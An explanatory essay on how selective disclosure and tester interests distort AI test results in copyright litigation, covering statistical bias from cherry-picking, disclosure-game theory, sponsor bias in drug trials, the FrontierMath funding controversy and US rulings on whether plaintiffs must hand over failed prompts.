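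A tester who stops at the first failure can greatly overstate the failure rate, even when honestly reporting how many attempts it took. Suppose the true rate, p, is 1 percent. A failure on the fifth attempt gives a reported rate of 20 percent, and one on the 200th gives 0.5 percent. Over many such tests, the average reported rate is p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm, or 4.7 percent, almost five times the true rate. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) analyses a rule that researchers must disclose everything up to a cutoff. Under this rule, they cannot drop an awkward result in the middle, but they still choose the cutoff.

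Researchers with no stake in a lawsuit also use different criteria for counting an output as memorized. Hayes and colleagues note that one earlier group required 50 matching tokens and another only 32. A looser definition, restated in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), counts any output within a set distance of the original. A tester could defend using any of these three criteria.

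Publishing a large share of the runs is weaker protection against cherry-picking than it seems. According to *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, a reporter who publishes the best half of all results can still claim an improvement where none exists, even with more datasets.

### When a test finds nothing

Developers tend to publish tests in which the alleged failure did not appear. Such a test puts an upper limit on the failure rate, though it can't prove that the rate is zero. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate p at which n trials would produce no failures only 5 percent of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

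A system that never fails in 300 attempts may still have a failure rate of up to about 1 percent. A chatbot that passed all 30 prompts in one of NewsGuard's audits could still fail on nearly 10 percent of similar prompts.

The rule of three can mislead when attempts aren't independent. It gives an upper limit of 44 copies per million outputs when applied to the 68,000 clean outputs that OpenAI's expert collected. But those outputs concerned only 710 articles, and a model that never memorised an article will keep producing clean outputs about it however often the expert asks. The sample size for estimating how many articles his prompts could extract is therefore 710, which gives an upper limit of 0.42 percent of articles.

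The rule also assumes that the developer ran only the test it published. If the true failure rate is 1 percent and a developer runs ten separate batches of 300 prompts, it has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one batch with no failures, which it could publish alone.

### Why silence can count against a party

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modeled a salesman who has data about his product. He can conceal any of it but can't misreport it, and the buyer knows that the salesman wants a sale. Milgrom proved that, in equilibrium, the salesman discloses everything relevant to the buyer's decision.

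The reasoning works the same way for test scores. Suppose ten developers have all run the same test, everyone knows this, and their scores are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. If all ten kept quiet, customers would assume the average, 55, so those with 60 or more would gain by publishing. Customers would then assume that the silent developers averaged 30, and those with 40 and 50 would publish too. After two more rounds of this process, which economists call unravelling, only the developer with 10 would still be silent, and customers could infer its score.

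By this logic, when a party doesn't say how many attempts it made, readers should suspect a great many if it is a plaintiff showing failures, and very few if it is a developer reporting a test with no failures.

Milgrom's proof relies on a strong assumption, that the buyer can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." He mentions that N, the number of facts the seller has, could instead be random and impossible to verify, but says he does not explore that case. A tester who does not disclose the number of attempts falls under the case he left unexplored.

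Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only k of the N pieces of data, so the salesman shows the k most favourable. A judge who reads 100 examples of copying is in a similar position. She can work out a minimum success rate only if she knows N.

In 1986 Milgrom and John Roberts compared sophisticated decision-makers, who draw conclusions from silence, with unsophisticated ones, who learn only what someone tells them. Beniers, Dur and Swank explain in *Sequential Advocacy* (2003) that unsophisticated decision-makers benefit from hearing several parties with conflicting interests, because one may disclose what another conceals. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the 1986 paper's condition for full disclosure as a requirement that some party wants the truth known, whatever the truth is.

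In the Times case, it seems that one side or the other would want the facts known, but that side also needs the means to prove them. If the Exhibit J prompts rarely worked, OpenAI would want the public to know, and it has API logs it can use to count how often they did. If copying were common in ordinary use, the publishers would want that known, but they couldn't show it until they received the output logs.

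### Innocent reasons for silence

Unravelling stops if a silent party may have nothing to disclose. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) traces this result to Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988). Suppose each developer has a 50 percent chance of having run the test, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Developers that score below about 41 then stay silent, and customers can't tell them from developers that never ran the test. The hidden scores average about 21 and the untested developers would average 50, so the weighted average for all silent developers is about 41. A developer that scores above that gains nothing by hiding its result.

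*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes how unravelling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and a party can't prove that it has no more. For example, a tester can publish 200 runs but can't easily prove that it did no others.

Gao's model covers parties with large datasets, and in it, uncertainty about how much data a party started with hurts honest parties who have little. Suppose a small newsroom runs 200 prompts and gets two failures, a rate of 1 percent. A rich litigant runs 20,000 prompts, also gets two failures, and releases them with only 198 of the clean runs. The two released datasets look the same, so a careful reader has to discount both. A party can gain more by leaving out results when readers know less about how much data it started with.

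A party that reports some unfavourable results may still be selecting its evidence. Wioletta Dziuda's *Strategic Argumentation* models an expert who can't lie but can choose which evidence to reveal. Gao notes that in this model, a strategic expert may reveal some bad news because an honest one would. A plaintiff who publishes a few failed attempts, or a developer who admits a few copies, may be doing the same.

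A party may also withhold results because disclosure is costly. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that costs prevent full disclosure only if they outweigh its benefits. Posting a file of failed prompts costs almost nothing, so expense is a poor reason to withhold it. Lawyers have a better reason, since publishing their tests may weaken the legal protection for work product, the material they prepare for a lawsuit. Developers can cite their users' privacy when the evidence consists of real conversations, as OpenAI did. These reasons make withholding less suspicious, but readers still don't know what the missing runs contain.

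A yes-or-no decision also reduces the pressure to disclose. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines decision-makers who choose among a few options, a setting in which parties may not disclose everything. If a judge only has to decide whether a claim can proceed, a plaintiff whose evidence is good enough gains nothing by revealing exactly how good it is. Plaintiffs with strong evidence and those with middling evidence can then present the same selection of examples.

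### Two opposed testers

Someone has to look for evidence before anyone can disclose it. In *Advocates* (1999), Dewatripont and Tirole argued that two opposed investigators can be easier to motivate than one neutral one. In their model, as Beniers and colleagues present it, a decision-maker chooses A, B or the status quo. She can't verify how hard anyone searched, so she must base rewards on the decision. Evidence for A and evidence for B cancel out, so she keeps the status quo whether an investigator finds both or neither.

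Suppose each search has a 40 percent chance of finding evidence, and a neutral investigator earns a reward whenever the decision moves away from the status quo. Searching on one side gives the investigator a 40 percent chance of the reward. Searching on both raises it only to 48 percent, because the findings may cancel out. An advocate for A earns a reward only if A wins. Searching raises the chance of that reward from zero to 24 percent if the advocate for B searches too. At these odds, getting a neutral investigator to do both searches takes three times as much in expected rewards as getting two advocates to do one each.

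The argument fits the effort in the Times litigation, where the publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts. It is much less reassuring about what the parties publish, because Beniers and colleagues assume that agents can't conceal what they find. In their model, a search for evidence on one side also never turns up evidence for the other. Tests of AI systems do turn up such evidence, since each attempt that fails to produce a copy helps the developer, and the plaintiff's tester holds that result.

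The developer can run its own attempts in reply, and a court is better off hearing both. But combining two selected samples doesn't produce a complete one. If a publisher shows ten copies and a developer shows 1,000 clean answers, each set chosen from an unknown number of attempts, nobody can calculate from those 1,010 outputs how often the system copies.

Letting the sides question each other about missing runs may not fix the problem of selective disclosure. Fluet and Lanzi, in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, modelled two parties who gather evidence and choose what to disclose. They found that cross-examination without appropriate safeguards makes the court's decisions worse. A cross-examiner also has an interest in persuading the court that the opponent hid something relevant.

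### When a picked sample beats a random one

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) showed that selection can make evidence more informative. *Discussion of "Strategic Sample Selection"* (Kirkegaard, 2017) describes the setting in an earlier draft. An evaluator accepts or rejects something after seeing one result, x = θ + ε, where θ is the true value and ε is random noise. The question is whether the evaluator does better with a random result or one that the researcher selected.

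Suppose the researcher shows the highest of k results, and the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 100 results is about 2.5 too high on average, but its standard deviation is only about 0.43. An evaluator who knows that k is 100 can therefore subtract 2.5 and get a better estimate of θ than one random result would give.

Selection can help or harm the decision maker, depending on the kind of noise in the results. The University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* gives a condition based on the reverse hazard rate, which is the probability density at a value divided by the probability of getting that value or less. Selection always helps if this rate is "log-supermodular" and always harms if it is "log-submodular". When the result is a true value θ plus noise ε, selection helps if the logarithm of the rate,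 plotted against ε, curves downwards, and harms if it curves upwards. The curve is downwards for normal noise, so selection helps, but upwards for exponential noise, which has a long tail of high values, so selection harms.

Selection can also help when a test has only two outcomes, failure or no failure, as many AI tests do. If the true failure rate is either 1 percent or 0.01 percent, one random attempt will almost certainly show no failure, and the judge will learn very little. If a tester makes 100 attempts and shows a failure whenever there is one, the judge will see a failure 63 percent of the time at the higher rate and 1 percent of the time at the lower. She would learn even more from all 100 results, but if she can look at only one, she should prefer the tester's pick.

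But she has to know that there were 100 attempts. The evaluator in the example with normal noise likewise needs to know k, the number of results. The highest of ten results is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high, and the highest of 1,000 is about 3.2 too high, so the evaluator can't choose the correction without k.

A party may be able to show that it has withheld no tests if its audience knows the most it could have run. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models an expert who commits publicly to one experiment and can then run others in private. If the audience knows the maximum number of extra experiments, the expert can run that many, even uninformative ones, and disclose them all to prove that none is missing. If the audience is sufficiently unsure of the maximum, and the expert could gain from selective disclosure, the expert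 can't be as persuasive as one who had committed to running no extra experiments.

Drug companies register some trials in advance but can run others after approval. Registering one AI test in advance would likewise leave room for selective reporting if the tester could run others unseen. A developer can compare the number of tests an outsider reports with its own API logs, if it can identify all the tester's accounts. Outsiders have no comparable record of the tests a developer runs on its own machines.

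## How much does a stake in the outcome change what a test finds?

A party in a dispute can influence a test's results as well as leave some out, because it chooses the experts, the comparison, and often the graders. Researchers have studied these influences for much longer in forensic psychology and medicine than in AI testing.

### Experts who believe they are on one side

*Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* recounts a 2013 experiment in which Murrie and colleagues paid forensic experts, who assess offenders for courts, to score the same case files. They led some experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others to believe they were working for the defence. The experts tended to skew their scores towards the side they thought had hired them, which Murrie and colleagues call "adversarial allegiance".

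Most other research uses records of real cases. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that such records can reveal partiality but can't explain it, because lawyers may hire experts who already agree with them. Suppose that honest experts would give an offender an average risk score of 20, with a standard deviation of 3, and that each side consults ten of them and hires the most helpful. On average, the prosecution's expert will give a score of about 24.6 and the defence's about 15.4, although nobody has changed their mind to please a client. In the 2013 experiment, the researchers decided which side each expert would believe they were working for, so this kind of selection can't explain the gap.

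Being hired by one side can make experts feel part of a team, according to *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*. It can also lead them, without their noticing, to emphasise evidence that fits their client's position and disregard the rest. In surveys, forensic evaluators recommend willpower and introspection as remedies for bias, and see more bias in their colleagues than in themselves. A tester's sincere assurance of objectivity is therefore weak evidence that the tester is unbiased.

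Many AI tests leave as much room for judgment as a forensic score does. Suppose the Saltmarsh Gazette has 1,000 chatbot summaries of its articles graded for distortion. Of these, 40 are plainly wrong and another 100 are debatable. A grader who thinks the Gazette is paying might fail 70 of the debatable summaries, while one who thinks the developer is paying might fail 30. The first would report a failure rate of 11 percent and the second 7 percent for the same summaries.

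A program that counts matching words leaves no such room for judgment once someone has set the minimum length of a match. According to OpenAI, experts on both sides found nearly the same rate of copying in user conversations, and when they prompted the models directly, OpenAI's expert extracted a larger share of the text than the publishers' experts did. The design of those tests evidently mattered more than who paid for them.

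### Who pays for drug trials

Medicine offers far more data, because most reports of clinical trials declare who funded them. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has repeatedly compared industry-sponsored studies with others. One of its reviews, of 48 papers, found that sponsored studies were more likely to report that a drug or device worked and less likely to find harms. They were also more likely to conclude that the treatment was beneficial, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*. A later Cochrane review, by Lundh and colleagues in 2017, combined 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that its results were the same as or similar to those of earlier reviews.

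*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives an idea of the size of the effect among prominent trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials funded only by industry (92 percent) and in 85 of the 106 funded by industry and others (80 percent). That is a difference of 12 percentage points, though unfavourable results were much rarer when industry was the only funder, at one in 13 compared with one in five. The odds ratio is 2.9, but this does not mean that favourable results were nearly three times as common.

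Some of that gap may have causes other than bias. Companies may be more willing to pay the whole cost of a trial when a drug already looks promising. They may also compare the drug with a weak rival, which gives an accurate but not very informative result. Every trial in this comparison had some industry money, so it doesn't show how sponsored trials differ from fully independent ones.

Results favoured the sponsor in 89 percent of the trials with an available statistical analysis plan and in 88 percent of the others, so this kind of openness made little visible difference. Publishing a plan may do little to reduce a sponsor's influence, or few sponsors in either group may have had something to hide. Only five of the 409 trials made their data available, so outsiders had little chance of finding out which explanation is right.

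A much smaller comparison gives more reason to doubt that readers can judge studies by their methods. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* examined published reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews funded by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry funding. If funding made no difference, a split at least this lopsided would occur about once in 190 times. Yet the researchers rated three of the four sponsored reviews and 20 of the other 23 as having a high risk of bias. Those ratings would have given a reader no reason to trust the sponsored reviews less.

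Four reviews is a very small sample. The 95 percent interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from 2.3 to 127, so the direction of the effect is fairly convincing but its size is almost unknown.

These percentages don't carry over directly to AI tests. A drug company testing its own product resembles a developer testing its own model, but a plaintiff wants the product to fail, and the drug trials don't measure the effect of that kind of stake. There is also no collection of thousands of similar AI tests with declared funders from which to calculate a ratio. Repeating a chatbot test is also much cheaper than repeating a drug trial, so a party can more easily keep trying until it gets a helpful result, and an opponent can more easily check that result.

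### The paper on AI-written books

Fair-use decisions depend partly on how the use affects the market for the original work. Authors suing AI developers argue that AI-written books dilute that market by crowding out human ones. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a California case, Judge Chhabria thought this argument could decide such lawsuits, but the authors before him had no evidence for it. In *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026), the authors suing OpenAI argue that they don't need figures because OpenAI has the burden of proof and courts can rely on logical inference, though figures would still help them.

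In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 14,419 self-published genre-fiction e-books, such as romances and thrillers, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full text of each book through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, and matched the books to daily sales records. They left out books with almost no sales.

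| Share of text detected as AI | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 percent | 71.7 percent | 72.5 percent |
| Up to 25 percent | 17.1 percent | 16.2 percent | 16.2 percent |
| More than 25 percent | 20.0 percent | 12.1 percent | 11.3 percent |

These shares cover each book's pre-orders and roughly its first three months on sale. Books with more than 25 percent AI text sold worse than average, but their share of sales rose from near zero in early 2023 to about 20 percent by mid-2026. The basic pattern holds for any cutoff between 10 and 50 percent.

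The claim that they dilute the market is harder to establish. Over the period, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. But the study's design explains some of that fall. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so every book was new at the start and many were old by the end. Even if authors had released the same number of books every quarter, the catalogue would have been 13 times as large after 13 quarters, and revenue per selling book would probably have fallen because many books sell best soon after release.

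Chakrabarty and colleagues also made a fairer comparison of revenue from the same launch period for books released in different years. Revenue per book rose in 2024, but by 2025 it was below its 2023 level in six of eight genres. Among books with no detected AI text, it fell in seven of eight. So the decline isn't just due to many poor sellers lowering the average.

It could still have other causes, such as more competition from human authors or a change in what readers spend. Against these explanations, the paper cites a 35 percent rise in revenue for books without AI text in fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, the genre cluster where AI arrived last and had spread least. That is suggestive, but it is a single cluster, and fantasy may have become more popular for unrelated reasons.

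The paper acknowledges that its comparisons are "associational", but the same discussion says the study "documents the depressive effect of the massive entry of AI content titles" on sales of human-written books. The causal claim is more useful in court, but the data don't establish it. The detector also doesn't identify which company's model wrote a passage, so the study can't show how much of any harm came from OpenAI, or whether that harm would have happened without training on the plaintiffs' books.

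Another of the paper's results needs similar care. The paper measures how much of each book consists of rare expressions that also appear in a handful of existing books. The average was 41.6 percent for the 200 top-earning books with substantial AI text, 37.2 percent for the 200 top-earning books with none, and 19.1 percent for 200 literary prize-winners and nominees. The two groups of human-written books therefore differed from each other about four times as much as the AI-assisted bestsellers differed from the human-written ones.

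The plaintiffs stopped relying on the paper in October, after OpenAI accused their lawyers of funding it without disclosing that they had. The lawyers and the paper's authors deny this. Judge Stein's one-paragraph order barred the authors suing in two class actions from citing the paper and struck a supplemental report by another of their experts, Michael Lasinski. PayAuthors reported that the order did not rule on the funding or on other evidence of market harm. The order therefore isn't evidence that the paper is wrong or that OpenAI's accusation is true.

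The paper is connected to the dispute through its sales data as well as through Chakrabarty's role as an expert for the plaintiffs. The data came from an unnamed "Big Five" publisher, one of the largest in the US, and publishers could benefit if courts accept the dilution argument. The paper discloses where the data came from, but its closing statements on AI use, data, code and ethics don't mention funding or the authors' interests. Critics can check the calculations in the public code, but the agreement with the publisher forbids releasing the daily sales records, so they would need similar data to repeat them.

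### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In the FrontierMath case, OpenAI had the opposite interest, since it wanted a good result. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI created to measure the abilities of AI models. Epoch announced it in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that the model had solved about 25 percent of the problems.

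OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. Epoch AI later acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI owned them and had nearly all of the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

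Few people outside the two organisations knew this. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu wrote that its contract prevented it from naming OpenAI as the funder or disclosing OpenAI's access. He was replying to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the forum post that drew attention to the arrangement. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but not which one, and it told others nothing. Epoch AI concedes that the contract would have let it tell all of them that an AI company was paying. According to the post, the mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to discuss the problems by email, to prevent leaks.

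Epoch asked OpenAI for permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement before the November announcement, but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. It then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support". It explained the ownership and access in January 2025, after the post had appeared.

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Several people replied to the post that a developer can benefit from the problems without training on them. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a model on 250 problems, and each version has a true success rate of 10 percent. If their scores vary independently, the best of them will score about 13.5 percent on average. A developer that reports only that version will overstate its ability, even though no version has trained on the problems. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said publicly that the company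 had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all, but outsiders had no way to check this.

Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, he said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had run its own test on a holdout set, a group of problems whose solutions OpenAI had not seen. *bruce's Shortform* pointed out that Epoch was still developing that set, though Besiroglu had written as if it already existed.

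Epoch planned a holdout set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. This is a modest safeguard, because 50 problems are enough to detect only a large inflation of the score. A model with a true success rate of 25 percent could score from about 13 to 37 percent on them by chance. OpenAI could also have hired mathematicians to solve the questions, though nothing suggests that it did.

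Epoch also promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish the same information. Those promises address the concealment, but they don't prevent a sponsor from owning a benchmark or seeing its answers.

### Should readers discount a result because of who produced it?

Some people would judge a test only by its method. The best argument for this is that a copied paragraph is copied whether a newspaper or a university finds it. Discounting results because of the tester's interests would also let each side dismiss the other's tests, which would leave very little evidence in the Times case. The argument works well when readers can inspect the whole method and repeat the test, or when the output is itself proof, like the long passages in Exhibit J.

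But readers rarely see the whole method. They don't know which comparisons the testers dropped or how the testers settled doubtful cases, and the sweetener reviews suggest that formal quality ratings can miss whatever a sponsor changes. When such choices are hidden, knowing the tester's stake helps readers judge how they were probably made.

How much to adjust for a tester's stake also depends on whether the result favours the tester. Suppose an independent tester gives favourable results to 80 percent of good AI systems and 20 percent of bad ones. A reader who starts out thinking a system is equally likely to be good or bad should be 80 percent sure it is good after a favourable result. Now suppose the developer runs the test and gives favourable results to 95 percent of good systems and 50 percent of bad ones. The same reader should be only 66 percent sure the system is good after a favourable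 result, but 91 percent sure it is bad after an unfavourable one, compared with 80 percent if the unfavourable result came from the independent tester. These percentages are invented, but the same reasoning applies to plaintiffs. Readers should discount their reports of failure and give extra weight to their admissions of success.

By this reasoning, readers should discount the sales shares in the paper on AI-written books less than its conclusions about what caused revenue to fall. The paper describes in detail how the shares were calculated, while the causal conclusions depend much more on interpretation. OpenAI's FrontierMath score for o3 needed a larger discount when it was announced, because OpenAI had run the test itself on problems that it owned and outsiders couldn't see. Many readers had no reason to discount the score at all, since they believed that FrontierMath was private and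 that only Epoch would run it.

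## How have courts treated tests run by one side?

A judge has to decide what to do with a test more formally than a reader, who can discount it because of who ran it. The first question is whether the tester must hand over the runs that failed. US courts have mostly not required this so far.

### The authors' failed prompts

In 2023 the novelist Paul Tremblay and other authors sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that ChatGPT summarised their books so accurately that OpenAI must have trained it on them, and they attached an exhibit of prompts and summaries. OpenAI called these "preferred, cherry-picked" results. It asked for the authors' account details, records of how they had run the tests, and all their prompts and outputs, including those that did not support their claims. The authors refused, arguing that the tests were work product.

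On 24 June 2024 Robert Illman, a magistrate judge, ordered the authors to produce everything. Magistrate judges handle preliminary disputes, and a district judge can overrule them. Maatman, Donoho and Spurlock set out Illman's reasons in *California Federal Court Rejects AI Class Action Plaintiffs' Cherry-Picking* and welcomed the order as a win for defendants. Illman thought the results were closer to bare facts than to lawyers' thinking. He added that even if the law did protect them, the authors had given up that protection by putting many of the results in the complaint. He also found the negative results relevant to OpenAI's defence. The authors argued that OpenAI could question its own chatbot, but Illman answered that it could not reproduce their results without their settings and exact prompts.

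District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reversed most of this on 8 August. Her decision depended on the distinction between "fact" and "opinion" work product. A party can obtain its opponent's fact work product by showing a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to get the equivalent. Opinion work product, which reveals what a lawyer thinks, is almost impossible to obtain. Martínez-Olguín held that the prompts were opinion work product because the authors' lawyers had written them, so they revealed the lawyers' ideas about how to question ChatGPT.

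That also changed how much protection the authors had given up by publishing some of their tests. A party that discloses part of its fact work product can have to disclose the rest on the same subject. Opinion work product stays protected unless the lawyers' thinking is itself at issue and the other side has a compelling need for it. eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* reports that Illman had not found that either condition was met, and that OpenAI had merely stated that it needed the material. The authors still had to disclose the prompts and outputs behind the examples in their complaint, according to Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026).

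Martínez-Olguín's reasoning is convincing for the wording of the prompts, which could show an opponent which books the lawyers thought most promising and what approaches they tried. It is less convincing for the outputs, which ChatGPT wrote, and for settings such as how randomly the model picks its words, which reveal little about legal strategy. The number of attempts reveals even less, yet it can determine whether one copied passage is strong or nearly worthless evidence of a high copying rate. A court could require a party to disclose that number and let it keep the prompts secret, but neither judge did so.

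### The music publishers and Anthropic

A second California court faced the problem in *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers accuse Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, of copying song lyrics. The publishers had handed over about 4,659 pairs of prompts and outputs, which they said were all they had relied on. Anthropic also wanted the pairs they had not relied on. The complaint alleged copying on a "massive scale", and Anthropic argued that this claim would fail if each success had taken hundreds of failed attempts.

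Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused the request in her *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025). She agreed with the *Tremblay* ruling that failed prompts were work product. She found it harder to decide how much protection the publishers had given up. They had cited their prompts and outputs "only as examples of infringement", she wrote, and it was not yet clear what evidence they would use to prove that copying was easy or massive. She therefore considered a demand for every test too broad, but left Anthropic free to ask later for the facts behind specific claims.

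In effect, the publishers may keep their failed attempts private while they make an existence claim, but they risk losing that protection if they use the same tests to support a rate claim. This is a sensible line, but it does little about the complaint itself, in which the publishers had already alleged massive copying without having to say how often their attempts failed.

Van Keulen had a better source for a rate. In the same order she told Anthropic to hand over 5 million randomly selected pairs of prompts and outputs from real use, half from the weeks before the lawsuit and half from the months after it. Both sides accepted that about 60 pairs per million would be relevant. They disagreed about precision. If p is the expected share of relevant pairs and e is the margin of error as a fraction of p, the sample size for 95 percent confidence is

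n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (p × e²).

The publishers wanted a margin of error of 5 percent, which would require a sample of about 26 million pairs. Anthropic proposed 25 percent, or about 1 million pairs. Van Keulen chose roughly 11.3 percent, or 5 million pairs, of which 300 were expected to be relevant, give or take 34.

Anthropic's lawyers had used the company's own model, Claude, to format citations in their expert's declaration, and Claude invented a title and authors for a real article. A manual check missed the error. Van Keulen struck out the paragraph containing the citation and said the mistake damaged the credibility of the whole declaration, and she took this into account in her decision.

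The order was later used against OpenAI in New York. OpenAI complains that the Times and Judge Wang relied on Anthropic's having been "willing" to produce 5 million conversations. "Willing" overstates what Anthropic offered, since the margin of error it proposed implied a sample about a fifth as large.

OpenAI may also have weakened its own position by attacking the Times's tests, because a developer that calls a critic's prompts unrepresentative gives the court a reason to ask what representative prompts produce. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* reports that Wang found the logs relevant partly because they would help assess OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated evidence.

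### OpenAI's pursuit of the Exhibit J prompts

In 2024, OpenAI first sought the prompts from the Times's own testing, citing Illman's order. Law360's *New York Times Says Judge Nixed Ruling OpenAI Cites* (2024) reported that the Times told the New York court on 9 August, one day after the reversal, that the order no longer stood.

OpenAI tried again on 3 March 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026), it asked Wang for the prompts and outputs used to create Exhibit J, the Times's collection of copied articles, and for permission to question under oath the consultant who worked on it. No ruling on that request seems to be public. When OpenAI asked for judgment six months later, its argument about forced copying relied on newer tests by both sides' experts.

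The California decisions do not bind a New York judge, so Wang was free to rule either way. But discovery from the consultant was hard to get, because federal rules generally shield an expert whom a party hires for a lawsuit but does not plan to call as a witness. The exception is for unusual circumstances in which the other side has no practical way to get the same information. OpenAI had already searched its own API logs for the Exhibit J examples, and it can presumably still run the 2023 version of GPT-4. Its need was less obvious than that of an outsider with neither the logs nor the old model.

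### Should a party be able to hide its failures?

Suppose lawyers for the Saltmarsh Gazette prompt a developer's model with the openings of 3,000 articles, one prompt per article, get ten copies, and put all ten in the complaint. Under *Tremblay* they must hand over those ten prompts, and the developer can run each 1,000 times. It may find that they produce copies in 40 percent of runs, which would be damaging. But it can't learn from them that the other 2,990 articles produced nothing.

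The usual defence of this secrecy comes from *Hickman v. Taylor*, the 1947 Supreme Court case that established work-product protection. The Court feared that lawyers would stop writing things down if their opponents could demand their notes. Similarly, if lawyers who test chatbots had to reveal every failed attempt, they might make only a few attempts and stop at the first success. The court would then have less evidence, and the reported success rate could still be far too high.

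Failed attempts also matter less to some legal claims than to others. If the chatbot unlawfully copied ten articles, that copying is still unlawful even if 2,990 other attempts produced no copying. Failed attempts matter much more when a judge has to decide how much the copying harms a newspaper's market, or whether a developer should have known that its product copied routinely.

One argument against secrecy is that a complaint has a much larger audience than the court. Newspapers report the ten copies on the day the Gazette sues, while the developer may wait years for a chance to show how unusual they were. Illman's point about replication matters even in court, because the developer can write its own prompts but will not know whether they resemble the ones that failed for the Gazette.

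The protection seems reasonable for prompts but too broad when it also covers the number of attempts and successes. Disclosing only those numbers and the model's version and settings would reveal little of the lawyers' strategy.

Developers can benefit from the same protection. If OpenAI's lawyers commissioned 20 tests and used only the most favorable one, they could cite *Tremblay* to withhold the other 19. In February 2026 the New York court also refused to open OpenAI's confidential communications with its lawyers to inspection just because the company had denied wrongdoing, according to Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved*. Work-product protection covers only material prepared for litigation, so a developer whose engineers routinely measure copying to improve its product will usually have to hand over the results, including unfavorable ones.

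Publishers face a similar limit when their journalists do the testing. In the criminal case *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that documents a defendant had made with an AI tool on his own initiative were not work product, even though he later sent them to his lawyer. Baker Donelson's *A Legal Framework for the Discoverability of AI* concludes that protection often depends on who used the tool and how closely lawyers directed them. A newspaper may therefore have to reveal all its attempts if its reporters test a chatbot for a story, but may not have to if its lawyers run the same prompts.

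Rakoff also treated typing into the AI tool as disclosure to a third party, which ended the confidentiality between client and lawyer, as Inside Class Actions explains. That reasoning would be a problem for *Tremblay* if it were applied to work product. A party normally loses work-product protection by showing the material to its opponent, and the authors' lawyers had typed their prompts into their opponent's product.

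### When an expert presents the tests

Different rules apply when a party wants an expert witness to rely on its tests. Federal rules require the expert to file a report containing the "facts or data considered" in forming an opinion. "Considered" is broader than "relied on", so an expert who runs 3,000 prompts can't disclose only the ten that worked.

This helps to explain why much more is known about the later tests in the Times case than about Exhibit J. OpenAI can state how many prompts the publishers' experts used and how much text they extracted. For Exhibit J, it has given only its own rough estimate of "tens of thousands of attempts", in a filing quoted in The Decoder's *The New York Times allegedly paid someone to hack OpenAI's models*.

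Under the rule, an expert has to disclose only what she considered, so the Gazette's lawyers could run the 3,000 prompts themselves and give her just the ten successes. She would have to identify those ten, and the developer's lawyers could ask her who chose them and what she knew about the rest. If she had never asked about the others, her answer would probably embarrass the Gazette, but the court still wouldn't learn how many prompts had failed.

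Plaintiffs and developers can also hire two experts, have one run tests in private, and call only the other to testify. OpenAI's expert reported 68,000 clean outputs with a stated sample and method, which makes them much better evidence than a press statement. But the report does not rule out that someone else tested the models for OpenAI and got a worse result.

### What judges have made of the outputs

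At the start of a US lawsuit, a judge normally assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so a few selected examples can be enough to keep a claim from being dismissed. Later the judge has to decide what those examples prove.

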